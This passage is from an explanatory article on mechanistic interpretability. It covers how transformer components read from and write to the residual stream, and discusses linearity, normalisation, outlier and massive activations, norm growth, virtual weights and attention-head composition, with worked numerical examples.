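# The residual stream as a linear communication channel between transformer layers

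## What is the residual stream?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token. Every layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its output back to them. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. The length of each vector is called the width, d. It is 768 in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still use for experiments.

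The residual stream is central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described the stream as a communication channel, in which one part of the network adds a vector to the stream and a later part reads it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. They predict the next token at every position in a text, and the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones.

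The model first looks up the current token's vector in the embedding, a table that holds one vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream.

A series of layers follows, each with two sublayers. One is an attention block, made of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a query, key and value vector for every position. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines how much of the second position's value the head carries to the first. The other sublayer is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function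 such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies a fixed vector by the result. "Component" here means a single head or neuron.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream vector into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token. The logits determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

### The update rule

Let x(l) stand for the stream at one position as it enters layer l, with a(l) for the attention block's output there and m(l) for the MLP block's output. The rule is

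x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l).

The two sublayers work in sequence. The attention block computes a(l) from x(l), at this position and the earlier ones, while the MLP block computes m(l) from x(l) + a(l), so a neuron can respond to something that a head in the same layer has just added. Substituting the rule into itself, layer after layer, gives the unrolled form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call central to mechanistic interpretability:

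x(L) = x(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1).

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier sublayers have added. This sum leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector each sublayer takes in. Because the sum is exact, the input to every later component can be split completely into contributions from identifiable sources, as Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*.

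A researcher who has recorded each contribution can split the stream this way, but the model has only the total. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which cannot retrieve the output of layer 3 separately. It can use only what its input weights extract from the sum, to which every layer in between has also added.

### Heads and neurons add separately

The update rule treats the attention block's output as a single vector, and the usual description of the block obscures that this vector can be split into a contribution from each head. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani et al. (2017) stack the outputs of all heads into one vector and multiply it by one output matrix. Their model has eight heads with 64 output numbers each, so the stacked vector has 512 entries, the same as the model's width.

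Elhage and colleagues cut the output matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head. Call the blocks O₁ to O₈ and the heads' outputs r₁ to r₈. Then

[O₁ O₂ … O₈] · [r₁; r₂; …; r₈] = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O₈r₈.

The first 64 columns of the matrix multiply only the first 64 entries of the stacked vector, the next 64 columns multiply only the next 64 entries, and so on. For example, if two heads output one number each, 4 and 5, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (2, 3), then multiplying the matrix by the stacked vector (4, 5) gives (14, 15). Treating the heads separately also gives 4·(1, 0) + 5·(2, 3) = (4, 0) + (10, 15) = (14, 15). Each head therefore has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the stream, independently of the other heads in the block. Programmers keep the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

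The output of an MLP block can be split up in the same way. The output matrix has one vector per neuron, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant bias. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies this decomposition to the gated MLPs of newer models, where the activation comes from a more complicated formula but still multiplies a fixed vector. The decomposition also holds for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of several alternative MLPs, because every expert takes its input from the same stream and adds its output to it, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes. The unrolled sum can therefore run over individual heads and neurons instead of whole blocks.

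### Reading and writing

A component's write is the vector it adds to the stream. Its read is the linear projection (here, multiplication by a fixed matrix) through which it takes its input.

A neuron reads from the stream using a vector r of d weights. It computes the dot product r·x by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives one number. It then writes a multiple of one fixed vector w, so it reads from one direction of the stream and writes to one direction.

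A head has three read matrices, for queries, keys and values. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues each of them turns 512 numbers into 64. Suppose a head at position i gives weight A(i, j) to position j. With W_V for its value matrix and W_O for its output matrix, it adds to the stream at position i

the sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j),

where x(j) is now the stream at position j. Elhage and colleagues stress that this formula has two separable parts. The weights A settle which positions the head takes information from, and the product W_O W_V settles what it takes and how that looks on arrival.

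A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. W_O W_V is a 512-by-512 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because W_V first reduces the input to 64 numbers. The head can therefore write only into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and the value it reads depends only on the input's component in another subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

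Each attention head writes to a subspace that is small compared with the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes for these subspaces, while the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write to subspaces that share no direction. Whether a later component picks up what a head wrote depends on the angle between the subspace it reads from and the one the head wrote to.

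### An example in four dimensions

Take a stream of width 4 and a token whose embedding is (2, 1, 1, −1).

The writer is a neuron with read direction (1, 1, 0, 0) and write direction (0, 0, 1, 1). Its read gives 2 + 1 = 3. ReLU leaves 3 as it is, since 3 is positive. The neuron's write is 3 · (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 3, 3), and the stream becomes

(2, 1, 1, −1) + (0, 0, 3, 3) = (2, 1, 4, 2).

Two later neurons read this vector. The first reads along (0, 0, 1, 1), the same direction as the write, and computes 4 + 2 = 6. The second reads along (0, 0, 1, −1), which is orthogonal to the write, and computes 4 − 2 = 2. Because reading is linear, each result is the sum of what the neuron reads from the embedding and what it reads from the write. The table adds a third reader that lies between these two.

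| Read direction | Cosine with the write | Part from embedding | Part from write | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The orthogonal reader reads the same two coordinates that the writer changed. The write moved them from 1 to 4 and from −1 to 2, but the reading stayed at 2. Direction separates the signals, so comparing which coordinates the two components use would not show that the write leaves this reading unchanged. Deleting the writer would lower the tuned reader's reading from 6 to 0 and keep the orthogonal reader's at 2.

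The third reader, at an angle of 45 degrees, gets 4, of which 3 comes from the write and 1 from the embedding. It is impossible to work out these proportions from the total alone.

### Features and how researchers look for them

Unlike in the example, nobody specifies the directions in a trained model, and it is not obvious beforehand what a direction would represent. Researchers use the term "feature" for a property of the input that the model represents, such as the language of the text or the presence of a colour word. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to one direction in the stream. If so, the dot product of the stream with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding the direction to the stream should shift the model's behaviour accordingly.

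Barez and colleagues define a feature more cautiously, as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. A direction is one possible structure among others. As evidence that features are directions, they cite above all the success of linear probes (classifiers that detect a property from a weighted sum of activations) and of steering a model by adding a single direction. They also cite representations that are plainly not single directions, and conclude that treating features as directions is an approximation that works in some settings. Even a direction that works may be only part of how a model represents a concept. For example, adding or removing one known direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

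Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions without naming the features first. This is a small separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the stream vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which yields a long list of activations, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero activation by the matching dictionary direction and sums the results. Training pushes the sum towards the original vector while keeping the number of non-zero activations low. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the stream has dimensions, sometimes millions, because researchers hypothesize that models store features in superposition, along directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may play no causal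 part in the model or may be illusory, so a dictionary entry is a hypothesis about what the model represents and still needs testing.

### Where the idea and the name come from

The additive design is older than the transformer, and its inventors wanted to make deep networks trainable. Interpretability played no part. One root is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from the 1990s whose memory unit feeds back into itself from one time step to the next. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, took the gates of the LSTM and applied them across layers. A highway layer computes

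y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)),

where H transforms the input and the gate T, a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, sets how much of the transformed version replaces the original. With T near 0 the layer passes its input through. When Srivastava and colleagues inspected trained networks with 50 layers, they found most outputs constant over many layers. These networks were using the "information highways" to carry information past layers that had nothing to add to it.

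Later in 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) dropped the gate in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had noticed that plain networks got worse with depth, even on their own training data. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, a plain network with 34 layers had a validation error of 28.54 per cent, against 27.94 for one with 18 layers. They used y = F(x) + x instead. The layers learn only the residual F(x), which is the difference between the input and the desired output, and a shortcut adds the input x back unchanged. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, compared with 27.88 for the 18-layer version. These residual networks, or ResNets, still applied a ReLU after each addition, so their state was not yet a plain sum.

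A few months later, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that if nothing but addition acts on the shortcut path, the state at any depth equals the initial state plus the outputs of all preceding blocks. In a plain network, which has no shortcuts, the state would be a long product of matrices. In a 110-layer network for small images, halving both the shortcut and the block's output at every step raised the test error from 6.61 to 12.35 per cent, and halving the shortcut alone raised it above 20 per cent. A clean additive path clearly helped training, but these experiments provide little evidence about how a trained network uses it.

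The name dates from the same period. Targ, Almeida and Lyman (2016), in *Resnet in Resnet*, called the part of their image network with shortcuts the "residual stream", to distinguish it from a "transient stream" without them. They included the transient stream because they thought unneeded information would be hard to remove from a purely additive network. Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2016) used the same name for the full-resolution path of a network that labels street scenes.

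The original transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues in 2017, used the shortcut but normalised the vector after every addition, so the simple sum does not hold for it. Many later models normalise only the copy that a sublayer takes as input and leave the stream itself unnormalised. The unrolled formula applies to these models.

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the name "residual stream" and the idea of a communication channel to transformers, crediting highway networks, LSTMs and ResNets. People who worked with transformers often called the vectors in the middle of the network "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" because it emphasizes the additive structure, which they considered important. They also thought "embedding" suggests that the vector at a position describes the token at that position, whereas they believed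 that some of its subspaces are often reserved for information about other tokens. They called the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Their detailed analysis covered only models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they did not claim that the individual ideas were new.

The view of the residual stream as a communication channel has since become standard. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only route by which components communicate across layers and positions. This is true by construction in a standard transformer, because components have no other input. The architecture does not guarantee that trained components keep their signals in separate subspaces, or that later components read particular earlier writes, so those claims need evidence from trained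 models.

Engineers can also replace plain addition with other designs. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) lists models such as DenseFormer that learn how to combine the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them with equal weight. "Attention residuals", a design from 2025, go further and keep each sublayer's output as a separate item that later sublayers can select. In such a model, layer 30 can fetch the output of layer 3, so the unrolled sum no longer describes what layer 30 receives.

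## In what sense is the stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", which they consider very unusual among neural networks. They mean that the stream only sums what components write to it, with no processing of its own, and that every component reads its input through a matrix.

The network as a whole is not linear, because its components apply non-linear operations between reading from the stream and writing to it. The neuron in the four-dimensional example read 3 from the embedding (2, 1, 1, −1) and wrote (0, 0, 3, 3). If every sign in the embedding were reversed, the neuron would read −3, ReLU would turn that into 0, and the neuron would write nothing. A linear map would write (0, 0, −3, −3). Attention is also non-linear, since a head multiplies its values by weights that depend on the stream. Without these non-linear steps,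 all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix.

### The rotation argument

A rotation matrix R turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Multiplying by its transpose Rᵀ undoes the turn, so RᵀR = I, the identity matrix. Take a trained transformer, leave normalisation aside for the moment, and multiply every embedding vector by R. The stream now starts at Rx instead of x. To compensate, replace each read matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ and each write matrix W_out with R W_out. A component then reads

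W_in Rᵀ · Rx = W_in x,

which is exactly what it read before, so it computes the same internal activations h. Its write is R W_out h, and the stream becomes

Rx + R W_out h = R(x + W_out h),

which is the old stream, rotated. The same two steps work for every later component, and an unembedding matrix multiplied by Rᵀ on the right gives the old logits. The two models have different weights and different stream vectors, but they behave identically on every input.

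Suppose the stream is two-dimensional with value (5, 0), and a neuron reads along (1, 0), which gives 5. Rotating both vectors by about 53 degrees turns the stream into (3, 4) and the read direction into (0.6, 0.8), so the signal is now spread across both coordinates. The reading is still 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5.

Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture makes an individual coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. The activations of the neurons inside an MLP block do have a privileged basis, because ReLU acts on each neuron's activation separately, so rotating the activations before ReLU would change the result.

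### Outlier coordinates in trained models

The argument concerns what the architecture permits, but trained models still favour particular coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel noticed in 2021 that a few coordinates of GPT-2's vectors take extremely large values, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) recounts. Tim Dettmers later found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers line up with the coordinate axes. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, even a large one should contribute only about 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate, where d is the width of the stream. At a width of 1,280, that is about 3 per cent.

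They examined a model of that width with 200 million parameters and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates. They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold and describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, treating the coordinates of one token's vector as samples. If every feature lies along a random direction, the samples should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The model's vectors were far from Gaussian, but randomly rotating them brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

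Layer normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, because it treats coordinates individually. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a version that does not, but the tails were at least as heavy as before. Another possible explanation was that models benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, because computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely. They tested this by rotating all the matrices of a trained model, and the loss barely changed.

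They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all reads and writes shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the same vectors had heavy tails in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the heavy tails nearly disappeared in the layers' coordinates too. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one. A transformer therefore does not need outlier coordinates to work, and the alignment seems to arise because all the layers train in the same coordinate system.

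The remaining candidate was the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. Adam rescales each weight's update using that weight's own gradient history, so its result depends on the coordinates used to express the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lacks this dependence because its updates are proportional to the gradient. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it.

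Caples and Neuhaus ran that comparison in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, using a model with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD it stayed near 0, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is strong evidence for a model this small, and they call it conclusive, but they did not test larger models and do not know what in Adam aligns features with coordinates.

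Trained models use these coordinates, whatever makes them stand out. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that in a set of modern models, these coordinates mostly help to predict frequent tokens, through their interaction with the unembedding matrix.

### Massive activations

More extreme outliers, called massive activations, occur at only a few tokens, almost exclusively the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. They often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed nearly every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98 per cent produced massive activations there, so position matters far more than the token's meaning.

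In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP block of the second layer writes the extreme values. They then stay almost constant until the MLP block of layer 31 writes values of the opposite sign. The sublayers in between typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to these coordinates. This is a simple example of additive storage, since one early write persists through most of the network without any component renewing it.

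Researchers disagree about how an MLP block produces such values. Sun and colleagues describe a block whose output grows with the square of the input's alignment with one trigger direction. Their derivation assumes that the block's activation function passes its input on almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this assumption holds for only a few models, and traces the effect to a single input coordinate that must pass a threshold. Both accounts place the origin in an MLP block, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* likewise finds that massive activations start at one layer and spread through the residual connections.

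### Which normalisation schemes weaken the argument

The rotation argument above omitted normalisation. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. It divides by the root mean square of the entries, which equals the vector's length divided by √d, and then applies the gains.

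The argument largely holds for pre-norm models, which normalise only the copy of the stream that a sublayer takes in. A rotation does not change the length of the stream vector, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. The gains act on single coordinates, but the read matrix that immediately follows can absorb them. LayerNorm weakens the argument slightly because subtracting the mean removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from every reader's input. Only rotations that leave this direction in place keep the model's behaviour unchanged.

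Other schemes fit the linear description less well. The original transformer normalised the stream after every addition, so the gains rescaled individual coordinates of the stream, and no single read matrix could absorb them. Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation to each sublayer's output, and no matrix follows it to absorb the gains. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a squashing function that acts on each coordinate separately. Components then no longer read the stream linearly, even up to a scale factor, and the rotation argument fails.

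Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that these schemes produced weaker outliers, even though they give individual coordinates a role by design. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Scheme | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 520 |
| Sandwich, normalising only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 92 |
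| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 |

Massive activations result largely from the pre-norm design, and models predict text just as well without them. Whether an architecture treats all directions alike does not reliably predict whether its trained models will have outliers.

### One scale factor for all writes

Elhage and colleagues set layer normalisation aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it is a fixed linear map plus a constant, "up to a constant scalar". That scalar is the same for every coordinate and every write at one position, but it differs from token to token and from layer to layer. With RMSNorm, and with the gains folded into the read direction r, a reader receives

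r·x / s = (r·x(0) + r·w₁ + r·w₂ + …) / s,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the writes so far and s is the root mean square of the stream. The numerator is still an exact sum with one term per write. Every write also contributes to s, however, and so affects every reader.

In the four-dimensional example, the stream after the neuron's write was (2, 1, 4, 2), which has length 5, so s = 2.5. If another component then writes (20, 10, 0, 0), neither reader reads anything from that vector, because it is orthogonal to both the tuned reader's direction (0, 0, 1, 1) and the orthogonal reader's direction (0, 0, 1, −1).

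| Stream | s | Tuned reader receives | Orthogonal reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, −1), embedding only | 1.32 | 0 | 1.51 |
| (2, 1, 4, 2), after the neuron's write | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| (22, 11, 4, 2), after the large write | 12.5 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The large write makes the stream five times longer and cuts both readings to a fifth. Even the neuron's modest write lowers the orthogonal reader's input from 1.51 to 0.8. Without normalisation, that input stayed at 2 in both cases. Orthogonality stops one signal from mixing into another, but with normalisation a write can still shrink the readings of all the other signals.

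Massive activations do this to an extreme degree. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a 310-fold peak in the norm (the length of the stream vector) at the first position of Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 2. Normalising such a vector leaves little besides the few huge coordinates. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ until the block that creates the extreme values, after which they point in nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities approaching 1. The sum still contains the earlier information about each token, but sublayers receive almost the same input for all these tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as implicit bias terms, meaning constants that hardly depend on the text.

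The scale factor also complicates measurement. Researchers often estimate a head's contribution to the logits by dividing its write by the s recorded in the original run. In the example, this method would assign the large write zero contribution to the tuned reader, but deleting the write would shrink s and raise the reading from 0.48 to 2.4. In GPT-2 small, the estimate differed from the true direct effect by about 50 per cent on average across all attention heads.

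Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) report that figure in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL, to run without layer normalisation. The two quantities agree exactly once layer normalisation is removed, as their post of the same title explains.

### The stream grows with depth

In pre-norm models s usually rises from layer to layer, because the norm of the stream vector grows. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. From layer 5 to layer 41 the norm grew by about 4.5 per cent a layer, or by a factor of 4.9 in total. The norm at the first token followed a different curve, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm fell over part of the network.

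To make the stream grow by 4.5 per cent, a layer's output would need 4.5 per cent of the stream's length if it pointed exactly along the existing stream, or 30 per cent if it were orthogonal, since √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30. Heimersheim and Turner found that adding uncorrelated vectors of the observed sizes would produce far less than the actual growth, so new writes must point partly along the existing stream.

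They also found that the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that training builds at least part of the growth into the weights. Their tentative explanation is that a component that receives only a normalised stream can't easily cancel an old write exactly, but can easily make its new writes slightly larger.

The stream's norm also grows in newer models, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth factors per layer of 1.111 in GPT-2 small, 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The Qwen rate cannot hold for long, because five layers at that rate would multiply the norm by 4.1, and the total growth over the range analysed was only a factor of 4.4. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that the norm grew by factors of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in a Llama model over the five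 layers it studied. The Llama norms were still the smallest of the three at each of those layers, by factors of 4.8 to 20.1. The absolute length of a stream vector is therefore of little use for comparing models.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why later layers tend to lose influence. At the start of training, all sublayers write vectors of about the same expected length, because normalisation gives them inputs of the same size. The stream grows from layer to layer as these vectors are added, so each new write is a smaller part of it. Training could compensate by making the weights in later layers larger, but most training recipes penalise large weights. When Llama 3.1 70B was run on ten maths problems, the writes grew more slowly than the stream. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first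 half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

In the four-dimensional example, an orthogonal write of length 3 turns a stream of length 5 by 31 degrees, but a stream of length 25 by only 7. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that a pre-norm model can effectively silence a layer by growing the stream, even though the layer still writes to it. Most architecture research treats this growth as a defect for that reason. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead interprets the growth as a code for depth, which also appears in the learned RMSNorm gains of LLaMA-2 7B.

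### What 24 layers do to an early write

Suppose a component writes a vector whose length is 10 per cent of the stream's, and no later component adds anything along its direction. The vector stays the same, but at GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 1.045 per layer, the stream grows by a factor of 1.045²⁴ ≈ 2.9 over 24 layers. The vector's length is then 3.5 per cent of the stream's, and a component with unchanged read weights receives about 35 per cent of what it would have received immediately after the write. At Gemma's rate of 1.077, if it held that long, the component would receive 17 per cent.

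*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) assumes that the norm of the residual stream grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially. The growth factor over a given number of layers then depends on the starting layer. Between layers 8 and 32 the norm would quadruple, so a contribution that stayed unchanged would fall to 25 per cent of its original size relative to the stream.

The scale factor shrinks all the writes in the stream by the same proportion, so a later component with read weights 2.9 times larger would recover the original reading in full. The scale factor alone therefore does not justify Kimi Team's conclusion that information from early layers is "buried". The early signal does become harder to recover when newer writes have added to the same direction, because larger read weights amplify those writes too.

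Several designs aim to stop the dilution, but they complicate the simple picture of the stream. Normalising the stream after each addition limits its length but can weaken the gradients needed for training, as *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) notes. Kimi Team's attention residuals drop the plain sum, and the language model Kimi K3 already uses a version of them. The model groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and lets each sublayer select from at most 9 stored vectors, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

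In an ordinary pre-norm transformer, the stream is an exact sum of writes, and each component reads that sum linearly after normalisation divides it by s. All writes at a position are divided by the same s, so their relative contributions to a reading do not change. For example, a write that accounts for three quarters of a reading before normalisation still accounts for three quarters afterwards. But the size of the reading depends on s, and therefore on everything components have written at that position.

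## How does one component pass information to another?

A component passes information by adding a vector to the stream, and a later component receives it if its read matrix responds to that vector. In the four-dimensional example, the writing neuron had an activation of 3 and a write direction of w = (0, 0, 1, 1). The tuned reader, with read direction r = (0, 0, 1, 1), read a value of 6 from the resulting stream, (2, 1, 4, 2).

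Other components usually write to the stream in between. If one of them adds (1, 0, 2, −2), the stream becomes (3, 1, 6, 0). The tuned reader still gets 6 + 0 = 6, because the new vector is orthogonal to r. Now suppose another neuron also reads along (0, 0, 1, 1), gets 6, and writes −0.25 · 6 · (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, −1.5, −1.5). The stream becomes (3, 1, 4.5, −1.5), and the tuned reader gets only 3. The original message is still a term in the sum, but the later write offsets half of it.

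### Virtual weights

The same steps work for whole MLP blocks. Let h be the list of activations in an early block and W_out its output matrix, so the block writes W_out h. A later block multiplies the stream by its input matrix W_in. If x stands for everything else in the stream, and normalisation is left aside, the later block reads

W_in (x + W_out h) = W_in x + (W_in W_out) h.

The matrix W_in W_out is fixed by the trained weights. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights because they act like direct connections between the two blocks, even if many layers separate them. Each entry is the dot product of a later neuron's read direction and an earlier neuron's write direction. In the example, the virtual weight is r · w = 2, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives the reading of 6.

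An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so there are more than 9 million virtual weights between any two MLP blocks. The model does not store these weights, and they cannot all vary independently. They form a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix whose rank is at most 768, because all information between the blocks passes through a residual stream of width 768.

Rotating the whole stream by R leaves the virtual weights W_in W_out unchanged, since W_in Rᵀ · R W_out = W_in W_out. The product is therefore a better guide to what the model computes than either matrix alone.

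### Queries, keys and values

For an attention head, the write matrix is the product W_OV = W_O W_V. A later head can read what this head writes through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition.

Queries and keys both affect where the later head attends. Its attention score for positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

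(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Let y_i and y_j be what the earlier head wrote at the two positions, and z_i and z_j the rest of the stream there. Substituting x = z + y gives four terms:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = z_iᵀ W_QK z_j + z_iᵀ W_QK y_j + y_iᵀ W_QK z_j + y_iᵀ W_QK y_j.

The term with only y_j is K-composition, since the earlier head's write enters through the key, and the term with only y_i is Q-composition. In the last term, the earlier head's write enters on both sides. Wang proves that the normalised strength of this two-sided connection cannot exceed that of the weaker one-sided connection, so it doesn't need a separate category.

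V-composition leaves the attention weights alone and changes what the later head carries. If the earlier head has attention weights A₁ and write matrix W_OV₁, and the later head has A₂ and W_OV₂, then their combined effect at position i is

the sum over k of (A₂A₁)(i, k) · W_OV₂ W_OV₁ x(k).

When one attention head reads another's output, the path through both has the same formula as a single head with attention weights A₂A₁ and write matrix W_OV₂ W_OV₁, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) similarly distinguishes queries and keys, which route attention, from values, which affect only the information transferred.

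GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair can form a virtual head, so virtual heads could in principle contribute a lot to the model's output. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model without MLP blocks by fixing the attention weights and removing only the V-composition terms. The loss hardly changed, although they thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

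*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies one example of each kind of composition in GPT-2 small. Two of these examples help the model complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before. An inhibition head reads this signal through its values and carries it to the end of the sentence. There, a mover head reads the inhibition head's output through its queries, attends less to "John", and copies "Mary". In the table, 3.0 means layer 3, head 0, counting from zero.

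| Read through | Matrix product | What the earlier write changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | W_QKᵀ W_OV | Where the later head attends from the position of the write | Inhibition head 7.9 to mover head 9.9 |
| Keys | W_QK W_OV | How much attention the position of the write receives | Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 |
| Values | W_OV W_OV | What the later head carries away from the position of the write | Duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 |

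### How an induction head reads through its keys

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Barez and colleagues use the example A B C A B, where the model should predict C because C followed the earlier B. The head has to attend from the second B to the C. But the embedding of C doesn't contain the information that a B came before it, so the induction head depends on an earlier head for that information.

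The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends at every position to the token before and writes that token's identity into the stream. In a stream of width 6, for example, coordinates 1 to 3 might record whether the current token is A, B or C. The head then copies the previous token's code into coordinates 4 to 6, so at a C that follows a B, the stream becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

The induction head computes its query from coordinates 1 to 3 and its keys from coordinates 4 to 6. At the final B its query is (0, 1, 0).

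| Position | Token | Stream | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 5 | B | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

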